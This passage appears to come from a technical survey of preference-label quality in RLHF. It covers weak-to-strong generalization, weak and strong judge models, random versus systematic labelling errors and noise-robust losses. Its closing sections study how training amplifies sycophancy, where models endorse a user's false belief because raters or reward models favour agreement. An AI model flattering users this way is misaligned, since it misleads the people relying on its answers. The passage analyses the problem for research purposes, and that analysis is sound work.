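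The ceiling is the accuracy of the large model trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that scores 70% has recovered half the gap between them, and a student that only copies its teacher has recovered none of it.

Students almost always beat their teachers. GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on 22 language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, when its teacher was about as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. But students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting the human preference labels used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

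Tao and Li dispute the pessimistic conclusion. They argue that human preferences are too noisy for accuracy on human labels to be a good measure, and that responses from the trained models give a better picture. Random noise alone can't explain the 10%, however. If a share $e$ of the test labels is wrong at random, a model with true accuracy $a$ appears to have accuracy

$$e + (1-2e)\,a$$

If test labels are flipped at random with probability $e$, every difference in accuracy shrinks by the same factor, $1-2e$, which cancels in the formula for the gap recovered. Systematic errors don't cancel, because the large model trained on human labels can learn the raters' errors and be marked correct for repeating them on a test set with the same errors. A student whose teacher did not pass on those errors would look worse than it is. So the 10% figure may be too low, but only if systematic errors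 are common in the labels.

The two studies also measure different things. Burns and colleagues measured how well a student predicts labels, while Tao and Li measured how good a chatbot's responses are after training. A chatbot may improve a lot by learning a few broad lessons, such as giving an answer instead of asking another question, and still be unable to predict labels when two responses are close in quality.

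Training rewards students for copying their teachers, so it is not obvious why students do better. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) suggests that the two models have complementary knowledge, which would explain how a student with 60% accuracy can reach 75% by learning from a teacher with 70% accuracy. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a mathematical analysis of reward models, similarly assumes that the strong model represents the task before it sees any weak labels. Under that assumption, the labels mainly show the model which of its abilities to use.

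But Burns and colleagues also found that when the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy on the preference data often rose at first and then fell, before it had gone through the data once. Accuracy fell because the student had started to learn the teacher's mistakes. They expect that plain training on unlimited weak labels would produce a perfect copy of the teacher.

The researchers reduced the copying on the language tasks by also rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's. When the difference between teacher and student was largest, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. No method worked in every setting. On the preference data, the student did better when it first learned to predict the text of the responses, without seeing which ones people preferred, but most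 of the gap remained.

Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors, which is encouraging if human errors behave similarly. Burns and colleagues warn that they may not, because language models learn from text written by people. Future models may be much better at predicting human mistakes than these students were at predicting a small model's, which would make the mistakes people share easy to learn.

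### Trusting only the confident labels

If a weak judge mainly errs on near-ties, it may help to give those pairs less influence. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, tried this by multiplying the loss for each pair by the weak judge's confidence:

$$C = 2\big(\sigma(s_w - s_l) - 0.5\big)$$

Here $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the weak judge's scores for the response it prefers and the one it rejects. Equal scores give a confidence of 0, so the pair has no effect on training. A difference of 1 gives 0.46, and a difference of 3 gives 0.91. The researchers trained the weak judge as an ordinary reward model on 30% of the human-labeled pairs and used it to label the other 70%.

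In their main comparison across model sizes, they trained eight larger models on HH-RLHF and on TL;DR, which gives 16 results. They measured how often a gold reward model scored the trained model's response above the same model's response before preference training. Confidence-weighted labels beat human labels in 14 of the 16 cases. Unweighted weak labels from Tao and Li's method beat human labels in only eight. On TL;DR, the unweighted labels did worse than human labels for all four OPT models, although Tao and Li had found the opposite for models of the same sizes.

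This rerun supports the view that plain weak labels and human labels are about equally useful. It is less clear how much confidence weighting adds, because most results come from a single training run and the scores vary a lot. For the same 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human labels for HH-RLHF, Afzali and colleagues report a score of 71.5% in one set of results and 64.4% in another. That difference is larger than the average advantage of about 5 percentage points they report for confidence weighting over human labels. They also call one UltraFeedback baseline "human", although that dataset's labels come from GPT-4.

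The comparison also changes both who labels the pairs and which pairs count most. It gives all the human labels equal weight. If raters also make most of their mistakes on near-ties, giving less weight to the same pairs might improve training on human labels just as much. In one pair on which the weak judge had very low confidence, both replies, as printed, read "You're welcome." A label for such a pair probably can't teach a model much, whoever gives it.

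Confidence may also be high when the judge is wrong. In one conversation where a user wants to avoid paying taxes, the weak judge preferred a reply that says to download something from a browser over one that links to a website, with a confidence of 0.9999. Neither reply declines to help, and it is not obvious why one is better. If most raters prefer confident falsehoods, a model fitted to their labels will also have high confidence on those pairs, so this method would give the raters' shared mistake more weight.

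Afzali and colleagues found that a weak judge built by Tao and Li's method matched only 52.1% of the human labels for HH-RLHF, barely more than chance and well below the 60.6% that Tao and Li reported. Yet models trained on the judge's labels did about as well on average as models trained on human labels. One possible explanation is that the judge's labels consistently favoured some quality that the gold reward model also favoured but the human raters did not. If so, the gold reward is a questionable measure of whether the labels were better.

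When Afzali and colleagues increased the judge's size from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, average agreement with human labels rose only from 62.5% to 65.7%. They suggest the gain was small because choosing between two responses is a simple task. But errors in the human labels would also produce a plateau like this, because no judge can predict a rater's careless mistakes.

The weak judge became much less useful when the larger model kept generating new responses for it to compare during training, and the results were substantially worse than with a dedicated reward model. Afzali and colleagues attribute this to the new responses becoming increasingly unlike those the judge had learned from.

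### What stronger judge models miss

Developers can also get AI labels by asking a powerful model to compare responses, without first training it on human choices. *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, by Lee, Phatale and colleagues, compared this approach with human labels. Tao and Li describe the results as nearly equal to those with human feedback, while Afzali and colleagues describe AI feedback as often better.

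Tao and Li tried the same approach with GPT-4, using a prompt that Lee and colleagues had suggested. The model trained on GPT-4's labels scored 4.52, compared with 4.63 for human labels and 4.84 for the weak judge's. Tao and Li conclude that a small judge trained for the task can be more effective than a very large one that only follows instructions. However, the weak judge had the advantage of being trained on about 50,000 choices by the same group of raters. The differences in score are also about as small as those between repeated runs, so they do not establish a ranking.

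Judge models tend to be more consistent than people, but consistency is weak evidence that they are right. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two judge models score 300 responses three times each. The 8-billion-parameter model gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of responses, and the 7-billion-parameter model did so for 92.3%. Yet their scores correlated at only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average scores from nine people. The people agreed with one another almost perfectly, with an average correlation of 0.967.

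That last figure is surprisingly high given how much raters disagree in other studies. All the responses came from one very small model, so the results may not apply to good chatbots. Tiwari also measured scores, not choices between two responses. The first judge's scores were 23 points too high on average, but raising every score equally would not lower the correlation, so these judges also differed from people about which responses were better.

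Even a strong judge model can miss a mistake that matters to the user. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took good answers to 500 difficult questions and had a model insert errors. In one example, the model removed the condition from an instruction to delete inactive accounts from a database, so the instruction deletes every account. Another model then revised each faulty answer, once with a simulated user's complaint and once without.

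The complaints helped Google's Gemini 3 Flash fix the inserted error, raising its success rate from 86.3% to 95.6%. But when the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the two revisions without being told what the error was, it chose the one made without the complaint in 37.8% of cases and the one made with it in 27.2%, and rated the rest as ties.

This isn't necessarily a mistake, because both revisions often fixed the error and the other one may have been better in a different way. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore looked only at cases where the revision made with the complaint had fixed the error and the other had not. Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the correct revision in 54.6% of these cases, and in 80.9% when a smaller model wrote the revisions. Ties counted as failures, so the remaining cases include ties as well as choices of the wrong revision.

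The researchers also tested complaints from real conversations, where the judge preferred the revision that resolved the complaint in only 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. These figures are less reliable because a model was also used to determine whether each revision had resolved the complaint, and its labels agreed poorly with those of human checkers on the real complaints (kappa 0.24), although they agreed well on the inserted errors (kappa 0.81).

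Judge models seem to have the most trouble with errors they could not have fixed themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the smaller model's revisions, it chose correctly in 87.7% of cases where it had been able to fix the error without a complaint, and in 72.2% of cases where it had needed one. The person who asked for the answer may notice such an error by trying the answer out, which is one reason to divide the work between people and models.

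## When do random labelling errors matter?

Random labelling errors matter most when a model has few examples to learn from, or trains on the same examples so often that it memorises them. Otherwise they mostly cancel out. Tao and Li randomly reversed almost 40% of their model's human labels, and the model still improved a lot. Random errors also distort test results, because a wrong label makes a correct choice look like a mistake.

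### What a flipped label does to the scores

Suppose attentive raters prefer response A to response B with probability $p$, and slips then reverse each label with probability $e$, whatever the responses say. A label favours A if the rater chose A and no slip occurred, or if the rater chose B and a slip reversed the choice. The share of labels that favour A is therefore

$$q = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = (1-2e)\,p + e$$

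If $p = 0.9$ and $e = 0.2$, then $q = 0.74$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 90% preference corresponds to a score gap of $\ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$, and a 74% preference to a gap of $\ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05$. The flips have halved the gap, but A still scores higher. Subtracting one half from both sides shows that this is true in general:

$$q - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The majority's choice keeps its lead as long as $e$ is below one half. The table shows how the lead shrinks as the error rate rises. Its last column gives the extra data needed to make up for the errors.

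| Share of labels flipped | Labels for A if $p = 0.9$ | Fitted gap if the true gap is 1 | Fitted gap if the true gap is 2.20 | Fitted gap if the true gap is 5 | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 1.00 | 2.20 | 5.00 | 1 times |
| 10% | 82% | 0.78 | 1.52 | 2.14 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 74% | 0.57 | 1.05 | 1.36 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 66% | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 58% | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 25 times |

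Large gaps shrink proportionally more than small ones. If slips reverse 20% of labels, no response can win more than 80% of its comparisons, however good it is, so the fitted gap can't exceed 1.39. A reward model therefore can't fit all the labels exactly. If A is 3 points better than B, and B is 3 points better than C, the labels imply a gap of 1.22 for each of those pairs, but a gap of only 1.38 between A and C, instead of 2.44. The fitted scores are a compromise between these gaps, but if raters compare every pair equally often, they still rank the responses correctly, because their order matches the order of the responses' win counts.

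Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* that if a reward model ranks all responses correctly, the best language model under the usual penalty is better on average than the starting model, even if the sizes of the scores are wrong. This is a weak guarantee, but developers can also partly make up for smaller gaps between scores. Halving every gap has the same effect on the language model as doubling the penalty $\beta$, so halving $\beta$ would undo it.

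Some rater habits also act like random errors. For example, a rater might pick the response on the left in a tenth of comparisons without reading either. If the order is random, half of those labels are wrong, which adds 5 percentage points to the error rate. A reward model can't learn the habit, because its input doesn't include which side a response was on. Nishimori and colleagues prove a general version of this, in which different error rates for the two positions average out to a single $e$. Their example is a rater who favours GPT-4's responses over GPT-3's regardless of quality. But the argument fails in that case if GPT-4 has a recognisable style, because a reward model can learn to give that style higher scores.

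### How much more data noisy labels require

With $n$ labels on a close pair, the observed share of votes for A typically misses the true share by about $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. Random flips leave this uncertainty almost unchanged but multiply the majority's lead by $1-2e$. To make the lead stand out as clearly as before, $\sqrt{n}$ has to grow by a factor of $1/(1-2e)$, and $n$ by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-2e)^2}$$

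The factor is 2.8 at an error rate of 20% and 25 at 40%. It is larger for lopsided preferences (almost 6 when $p = 0.9$ and $e = 0.2$), but such preferences need few labels to begin with.

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, derived a similar rule for DPO and related methods. They proved that a model trained on $N$ examples will very probably choose correctly on almost all new ones if

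$$e \le \frac{1}{2} - C\,\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}$$

Here $C$ is a constant, and $\gamma$ measures how tightly the model's internal representations of the examples cluster around two typical directions, one for each kind of example. Solving for $N$ gives the factor $1/(1-2e)^2$ again, apart from the slowly growing logarithm. The amount of data needed to tolerate the same error rate also grows about thirtyfold if $\gamma$ falls from 2 to 0.2. The proof covers only the early part of training on a simplified task with two kinds of prompt, so the exact numbers shouldn't be taken as predictions for a real chatbot.

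The same rate of random labelling errors can be harmless for general helpfulness but serious for a rare topic, because the effect depends on how many examples bear on the particular lesson. A collection of 100,000 comparisons may contain thousands that show a model should answer the question, but only 20 that show it should warn about a certain drug interaction. If 20% of those 20 labels are flipped, they carry about as much information as seven error-free labels.

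### When errors fall on hard pairs

Raters probably make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality. Im and Li model this by dividing the true score gap by a number $\omega$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\omega}\right)$$

A larger $\omega$ brings every label closer to 50/50, but labels stay more reliable on clear pairs than on close ones. With $\omega = 2.1$, a 90% preference falls to 74%, the same as when uniform slips reverse 20% of labels. At a true gap of 5, however, 92% of labels still favour the better response, compared with 80% under uniform slips. A larger $\omega$ shrinks all gaps by the same factor, so the scores can fit the labels exactly and a smaller $\beta$ can fully reverse the effect.

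The effect of random errors depends on how they are spread across pairs. As an extreme example, suppose raters choose at random on 40% of pairs and are always right on the rest, so 20% of all labels are wrong. A developer then needs about 1.7 times as many comparisons to get the same number of useful ones, instead of the 2.8 times needed if the errors were spread evenly. But the model can't learn which response is better in the pairs labelled at random, however much data the developer collects. This matters little if the responses in those pairs are almost equally good, but more if they answer difficult medical questions.

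### Adding errors on purpose

Nishimori and colleagues took 20,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, flipped some of the labels at random and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the data with DPO, in a single pass. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether the model's responses were more helpful than reference responses. The model's win rate was 84.5% with no added flips, 81.8% with 20% of labels flipped, 81.5% with 30% and 79.6% with 40%. On UltraFeedback, the win rate fell from 60.3% with no added flips to 55.5% with 40%.

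By the rule above, 20,000 labels with 40% flipped carry about as much information as 800 without added flips. Despite this loss, the win rate fell by only 5 percentage points, which suggests that the model could have learned most of what DPO taught it from far fewer comparisons. But we can't tell from the win rates how much DPO taught it, because the starting model was already a trained chat assistant and might have beaten many of the reference responses without DPO. Tao and Li's results are easier to interpret because they include the starting score. Reversing 39.4% of the labels removed about 30% of the improvement from training.

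Researchers who flip labels are also adding errors to labels that already contain some. If a share $e_0$ was wrong to begin with and the researchers flip a random share $e_1$, the new error rate $e$ satisfies

$$1 - 2e = (1-2e_0)(1-2e_1)$$

If Gemini's judgments in the audit by Song and colleagues are correct, about 17% of HH-RLHF labels are already wrong. Flipping 40% of the labels would then raise the error rate to 43%. So the experiment compares labels that contain errors with labels that contain more, and can't show how much better the model would be with perfect labels.

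In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on a reward model. The model learns how strongly raters preferred one response to another, on a seven-level scale from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". They trained it on HelpSteer2 after replacing some labels with randomly drawn levels. Its average score on RewardBench fell from 0.843 to 0.804 when they replaced 25% of the labels, to 0.757 at 50%, and to 0.722 at 75%.

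These percentages aren't comparable with flip rates. A random level favours the right response as often as the wrong one, so replacing 25% of labels reverses only about 11% of all labels and turns another 4% into ties. This loses as much information as flipping 12.5% of labels, and replacing 75% loses as much as flipping 37.5%.

The drop at 25% may also be due to chance. In another test, Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels one level up or down at random, which never reverses a preference. The average was 0.808 when they moved three-quarters of the labels and 0.846 when they moved all of them. Moving more labels probably doesn't help, so differences of about 0.04 seem to arise by chance. On a second benchmark, RM-Bench, replacing 25% of labels made no difference.

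Heavy noise has a clearer effect, especially on difficult comparisons. When the researchers replaced 75% of labels, accuracy fell from 94.1% to 87.2% on RewardBench's ordinary chat section and from 72.8% to 54.8%, not far above guessing, on its hard chat section. We would expect this if the model can learn broad differences from a few good labels but needs many more to learn subtle ones.

### Why some studies find a much larger loss

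Other studies find that noise does more damage. Im and Li cite a 2024 study by Gao, Alon and Metzler as evidence that language models can be highly sensitive to noisy preference labels, and that the effect varies between datasets. The effect may also depend on how long the model trains, and Nishimori and colleagues' own results show why.

Before the language model tests, a small image network was trained on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, with labels that usually favoured the larger digit. The network went through its training data 100 times, compared with once for the language model. With 40% of labels flipped, the network's accuracy fell from 89.8% to 58.3%.

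A network that has memorised its labels might judge a new pair by copying the label of the most similar pair it has seen. If so, randomly flipping a fraction $e$ of the labels should reduce its accuracy from $a$ to $(1-2e)a + e$, the same formula as for a single label. The measured accuracies follow this prediction closely.

| Added flips | Accuracy with the usual loss | Prediction if the network copies single labels | Accuracy with the ramp loss |
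|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.8% | 89.8% | 92.2% |
| 10% | 80.8% | 81.8% | 89.9% |
| 20% | 73.9% | 73.9% | 86.8% |
| 30% | 66.2% | 65.9% | 82.2% |
| 40% | 58.3% | 58.0% | 70.8% |

The last column shows that the noisy labels still contained enough information for a much better result. With the ramp loss, a pair stops affecting training once the network's prediction contradicts its label strongly enough, so a few persistent errors have less influence. The network trained with the usual loss seems to have fitted individual errors instead of averaging over them.

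The number of passes plausibly explains some of the difference in results, but may not explain all of it, because the two experiments also differ in their data, models and measures of success. This suggests that random errors are a bigger concern for anyone who trains repeatedly on a small preference dataset.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) go further in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, arguing that ordinary training inevitably makes a reward model memorise errors. They prove that the model's average loss is a mixture of the loss on correct labels and the loss on wrong ones, but it doesn't follow that the model will learn the wrong answers. With $p = 0.9$ and $e = 0.2$, the average loss is lowest when the model predicts A with 74% probability, which still favours the better response. A model can memorise the errors only if it can tell individual examples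 apart and trains on them for long enough.

### Removing suspected errors

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tried to correct errors instead of adding them. They trained a reward model on all the human labels in HH-RLHF, then reversed the 25% of labels that contradicted the model's scores. They did the same with TL;DR, reversing 20% of its labels. They then trained language models with DPO on the original and altered versions of each dataset, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare the models' responses before and after DPO.

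| Labels used for DPO | Win rate on HH-RLHF | Win rate on TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| After the reversals | 55.7% | 60.2% |

With about 4,000 test prompts, the 0.8-point gain on TL;DR could easily be chance. The 4.7-point gain on HH-RLHF is too large to be chance, unless separate training runs vary a lot. Xu and colleagues conclude that the reversals corrected more labels than they made wrong. This is plausible, and Claude's judgments provide evidence that doesn't come from the reward model.

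But the researchers reversed every label that differed from the reward model's choice. So the experiment in effect compared human labels with those of a judge trained on them, much as Tao and Li did, rather than with truly cleaned ones. Such a judge can average out random errors, as the nine-label example showed, but it can't detect an error that most raters make.

Suppose only 40% of labels are right on questions where a confident tone misleads people. The reward model learns the majority label and reverses the correct 40%, which raises the error rate from 60% to 100%. It detects only that a label is unusual, so it will also reverse the labels of people with unusual tastes.

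The size of the correction is another reason for caution. If 17% of HH-RLHF labels were wrong, reversing 25% must have made at least 8% of all labels newly wrong, even if it corrected every existing error.

Xu and colleagues then used the altered labels as the correct answers in all their other experiments. This affects their main result, a method for reducing the number of human labels needed. GPT-4o labels the whole dataset, a reward model is trained on those labels, and people check pairs where the reward model's scores cast doubt on GPT-4o's choice. On HH-RLHF, this raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels for 6% of the data. A model trained on the fully relabelled dataset reached 91.8%.

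However, the "human" labels came from the altered dataset, not from new raters, and the researchers had reversed a quarter of them to match the first reward model. That makes the high accuracy less surprising, since one reward model can often predict another's choices. On the original test labels, Song and colleagues' model reached only 68.5%. The RLTHF results are good evidence that a small number of well-chosen labels can reproduce a consistent set of judgments, but much weaker evidence that they can reproduce the judgments of actual raters.

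In one test, a reward model gained little from repeatedly correcting its own training labels without outside information. After five rounds with no new reference labels, accuracy on HH-RLHF had risen only from 75.0% to 75.7%. When each round added reference labels for another 4% of the sample, accuracy rose to 87.7%.

### Estimates of the error rate

Pan and colleagues estimated the share of noisy labels in five datasets using Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with a model's predictions.

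| Dataset | Who gave the labels | Labels checked | Labels flagged | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a model | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | A model | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |

These figures mainly measure how hard the labels are to predict from a single response, so they don't show that nearly half the labels in SHP, which come from votes on Reddit comments, are wrong. HH-RLHF has 160,800 training comparisons, and the table lists exactly twice as many labels, 321,600, so each response seems to have been counted separately, with the winner labelled good and the loser labelled bad. A good response is then labelled bad if the other one was slightly better, and Cleanlab may flag it even though the rater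 made no mistake.

Another reason random errors can't affect 39% of the preference labels is that no model could then match more than 61% of them, because nothing in the responses would reveal which ones had been reversed. Song and colleagues' model matched 68.5% of the HH-RLHF test labels, so random errors can affect at most 31.5% of them. The other estimates for HH-RLHF are below this limit, ranging from 15–20% in Gemini's audit to 25% in Xu and colleagues' relabelling. But these aren't pure counts of random errors either, since both methods can count an uncommon taste as an error.

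The low estimates in the table need similar care. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback. If a model always favours long responses, its labels are easy to predict, so Cleanlab would flag few of them even if many were wrong.

Pan and colleagues used the three datasets with low estimates to test a method that ignores suspicious labels instead of reversing them. They flipped some training labels and had the reward model ignore those that disagreed most with the labels of similar responses. On HelpSteer, this reduced the mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.063. The method worked best when the share of labels ignored roughly matched the share flipped, but a developer with ordinary data wouldn't know what share of the labels was wrong. Two language models trained with the reward model also had slightly better safety scores. On HarmBench, which tests how well models resist harmful requests, one score rose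 from 0.727 to 0.745 and the other from 0.953 to 0.965. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes correct labels are more consistent with one another than wrong ones, so it may fail when the errors follow a pattern.

### Losses that allow for errors

Another approach keeps every label but changes the loss. Let $m$ be the score gap that DPO assigns to the labelled winner over the loser, so that the ordinary loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$. Let $\hat e$ be the developer's guess at the error rate. Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, proposed a conservative version in 2023:

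$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{conservative}} = -(1-\hat e)\log\sigma(m) - \hat e\log\sigma(-m)$$

This treats each label as correct with probability $1-\hat e$. For any single pair, the loss is smallest when the model predicts the labelled winner with that probability. When $\hat e = 0.2$, that corresponds to a gap of 1.39, so training doesn't push the model to become ever more confident about one label.

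The robust version, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024, subtracts the second term and rescales:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{-(1-\hat e)\log\sigma(m) + \hat e\log\sigma(-m)}{1-2\hat e}$$

If $\hat e$ is correct, the robust loss on noisy labels equals, on average, the loss on clean labels. In the earlier example, with $p = 0.9$ and $e = 0.2$, ordinary DPO learns a gap of 1.05. The robust loss restores the gap to 2.20, while the conservative loss shrinks it further, to 0.59. The conservative loss protects against memorising single labels, but it doesn't undo the average effect of flips.

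Both losses assume that the error rate is below one half, that it is the same for every pair and that the developer knows it. The robust loss can fail badly if the developer overestimates the error rate. If the true rate is 10% but the developer assumes 20%, a 90% preference appears as 82% in the labels, while a 20% error rate would allow at most 80%. The loss then keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. The same can happen on clear pairs even when the estimate is right on average, because raters make fewer mistakes on those pairs than on close ones.

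Neither correction helped much in Nishimori and colleagues' experiments. They gave the robust loss the exact rate at which they had flipped labels, but that rate leaves out any errors already in the labels. The table gives the trained models' win rates.

| Loss | HH-RLHF, no added flips | HH-RLHF, 20% | HH-RLHF, 40% | UltraFeedback, no added flips | UltraFeedback, 20% | UltraFeedback, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
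| Ordinary DPO | 84.5% | 81.8% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 58.3% | 55.5% |
| Conservative | 84.3% | 80.8% | 79.7% | 60.2% | 56.8% | 54.4% |
| Robust | 84.4% | 81.6% | 79.7% | 60.4% | 58.1% | 55.2% |
| Sigmoid | 85.8% | 84.4% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 63.5% | 60.7% |

The disappointing results for the robust loss make sense if random flips mostly shrink the score gaps between responses and preserve their order. Restoring the gaps would then change how strongly what it has learned affects the model's behaviour, but add no information.

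The sigmoid loss, one of two that Nishimori and colleagues proposed, did better. It replaces $-\log\sigma(m)$ with $\ell(m) = \sigma(-m)$, for which $\ell(m) + \ell(-m) = 1$. When slips flip a share $e$ of the labels, the average loss becomes

$$(1-e)\,\ell(m) + e\,\ell(-m) = (1-2e)\,\ell(m) + e$$

The flips shrink the loss and add a constant, so the same model still has the lowest loss, and the developer doesn't need to know $e$ to find it. Each label's influence is also limited, because the loss can't exceed 1 however strongly the model disagrees with the label.

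The drawback is that this loss preserves only the order of the responses, as Nishimori and colleagues note. If 51% of people prefer A, the best gap between the responses is as large as if 99% did. That is reasonable when the minority made mistakes, but not when they wanted something else. The sigmoid loss also did better than ordinary DPO even when no labels were deliberately flipped, so added errors don't fully explain its advantage. It might come from errors already in the labels, or from some other effect of the loss on training.

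### Testing against labels that may be wrong

Random errors in a test set make good models look worse than they are. By the formula given earlier, a true accuracy of $a$ appears as $(1-2e)\,a + e$, so a model that is right 95% of the time matches only about 80% of labels when 17% are wrong. A model that is right 85% of the time matches about 73%, so the 10-point difference between the two shrinks to less than 7. The better model still scores higher on average, but telling the two apart reliably takes about 2.3 times as many test pairs.

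With independent errors, a perfect judge matches 83% of these labels, because it fails only when the label is wrong. But two raters who each make 17% errors agree on only

$$0.83^2 + 0.17^2 \approx 72\%$$

of pairs, since either of them can be wrong. So researchers shouldn't treat human agreement as the highest score a model can achieve. A judge model that matches raters 72% of the time is about as accurate as one rater, and a better judge can match them more often than they match one another.

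This doesn't depend on the errors being independent of the pair. Let $q$ now be the share of raters who choose the more popular response in a pair. The best a judge can do is to choose that response too, which matches a random rater with probability $q$. Two random raters agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, and the difference is

$$q - q^2 - (1-q)^2 = (1-q)(2q-1) \ge 0$$

The highest possible score equals the agreement rate only when raters are unanimous or evenly split on each pair. If raters chose at random on 57% of pairs and always agreed on the rest, both would be 71.5%. If they instead made independent errors, with the same chance of error on every pair, the same agreement rate would allow a score of about 83%. We can't tell from the agreement rate alone which limit applies.

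This may be why the best reward model in *RewardBench* averaged 74% on the older test sets, even though Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling at 60 to 70% because raters disagree. Collecting more labels for each test pair would raise the ceiling if the errors are independent. If three raters each mislabel 17% of pairs, the majority is wrong about 8% of the time, so a perfect judge could reach 92%.

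## Why do systematic labelling errors grow in training?

Random labelling errors shrink the score gap between a good response and a bad one, but a systematic error can give the bad response the higher score. Training then makes the model produce more responses of that kind, even if the difference in score is small. If raters choose a convincing but wrong kind of answer 60% of the time, training can raise its share of the model's answers from 2% to more than half.

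### From 2% to 54%

Suppose a model gives a convincing but wrong answer to some kind of question 2% of the time, and a correct one the other 98%. When raters compare one answer of each kind, 60% of their labels favour the wrong one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the wrong answer then has a score advantage of $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405$. The best solution to the RLHF objective multiplies the odds of a wrong answer by $e^{0.405/\beta}$, so with $\beta = 0.1$ they become

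$$\frac{0.02}{0.98} \times e^{0.405/0.1} \approx 0.0204 \times 57.7 \approx 1.18$$

Odds of 1.18 to 1 correspond to a share of about 54%. The table shows how the share depends on the raters and on $\beta$ when it starts at 2%.

| Labels that favour the wrong answer | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.2$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.3% | 0.3% | 0.04% | under 0.01% |
| 55% | 2.4% | 5.3% | 13% | 53% |
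| 60% | 3.0% | 13% | 54% | 98.5% |
| 70% | 4.5% | 59% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Training nearly eliminates wrong answers when raters are wrong 40% of the time, but makes them the most common kind of answer when raters are wrong 60% of the time. More labels from the same raters don't help, because they only give a more precise estimate of the raters' preference for wrong answers.

The example is simplified. It gives all wrong answers one score and all correct answers another. It assumes that training reaches the best solution, although developers usually stop earlier and the methods are approximate. It also assumes that the reward model has learned the gap between the two scores exactly, although few labels may bear on it. If 2% of answers are wrong, only about 4% of randomly chosen pairs contain one wrong and one correct answer. A reward model that can't distinguish wrong answers from correct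 ones gives neither an advantage.

### Agreeing with the user

A more general version of this calculation comes from Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, who study responses that endorse a user's false belief. If such responses start with a share $p$, the best solution changes that share by

$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

Here $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the responses that endorse the belief, and $m_0$ is the average over those that don't. In the earlier example, $m_1 = 57.7$ and $m_0 = 1$, which gives the same rise of 52 percentage points. Agreement increases exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$.

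The highest scores dominate these averages, so training can increase agreement even when the reward model scores it lower on average than correction. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other tenth win only 2% of the time. If all corrections score 0, the average agreeing response scores $0.9 \times 0.405 - 0.1 \times 3.89 \approx -0.02$. But with $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 52, because the model can stop producing the low-scoring tenth and produce more of the rest.

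The factor $p(1-p)$ suggests some protection against this amplification. Shapira and colleagues point out that a model confident enough in its own knowledge almost never endorses the false belief, so there is little to amplify. This protection is weak if $\beta$ is small and raters clearly favour agreement. At $\beta = 0.1$, a 70% preference for agreement would raise the share of responses endorsing the false belief from 0.02% to about 49%.

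The researchers tested how often real reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken view to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of questions, the endorsements scored higher on average. The share was slightly larger when the user instead challenged a previous answer and asked whether the model was sure.

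They then had a language model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more responses increased agreement with the user's mistake on questions where the reward model had favoured endorsing it, and reduced agreement on the others. Optimisation can therefore make responses more or less truthful, and on most of these questions the reward model favoured the truth. The researchers also found that a model endorsed mistakes more often after RLHF than before it.

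This is good evidence that a biased reward model changes behaviour in the direction of its bias, but weaker evidence that the raters caused the bias. The test began with reward models that were already trained, and a reward model may favour a false answer because it can't identify the true one.

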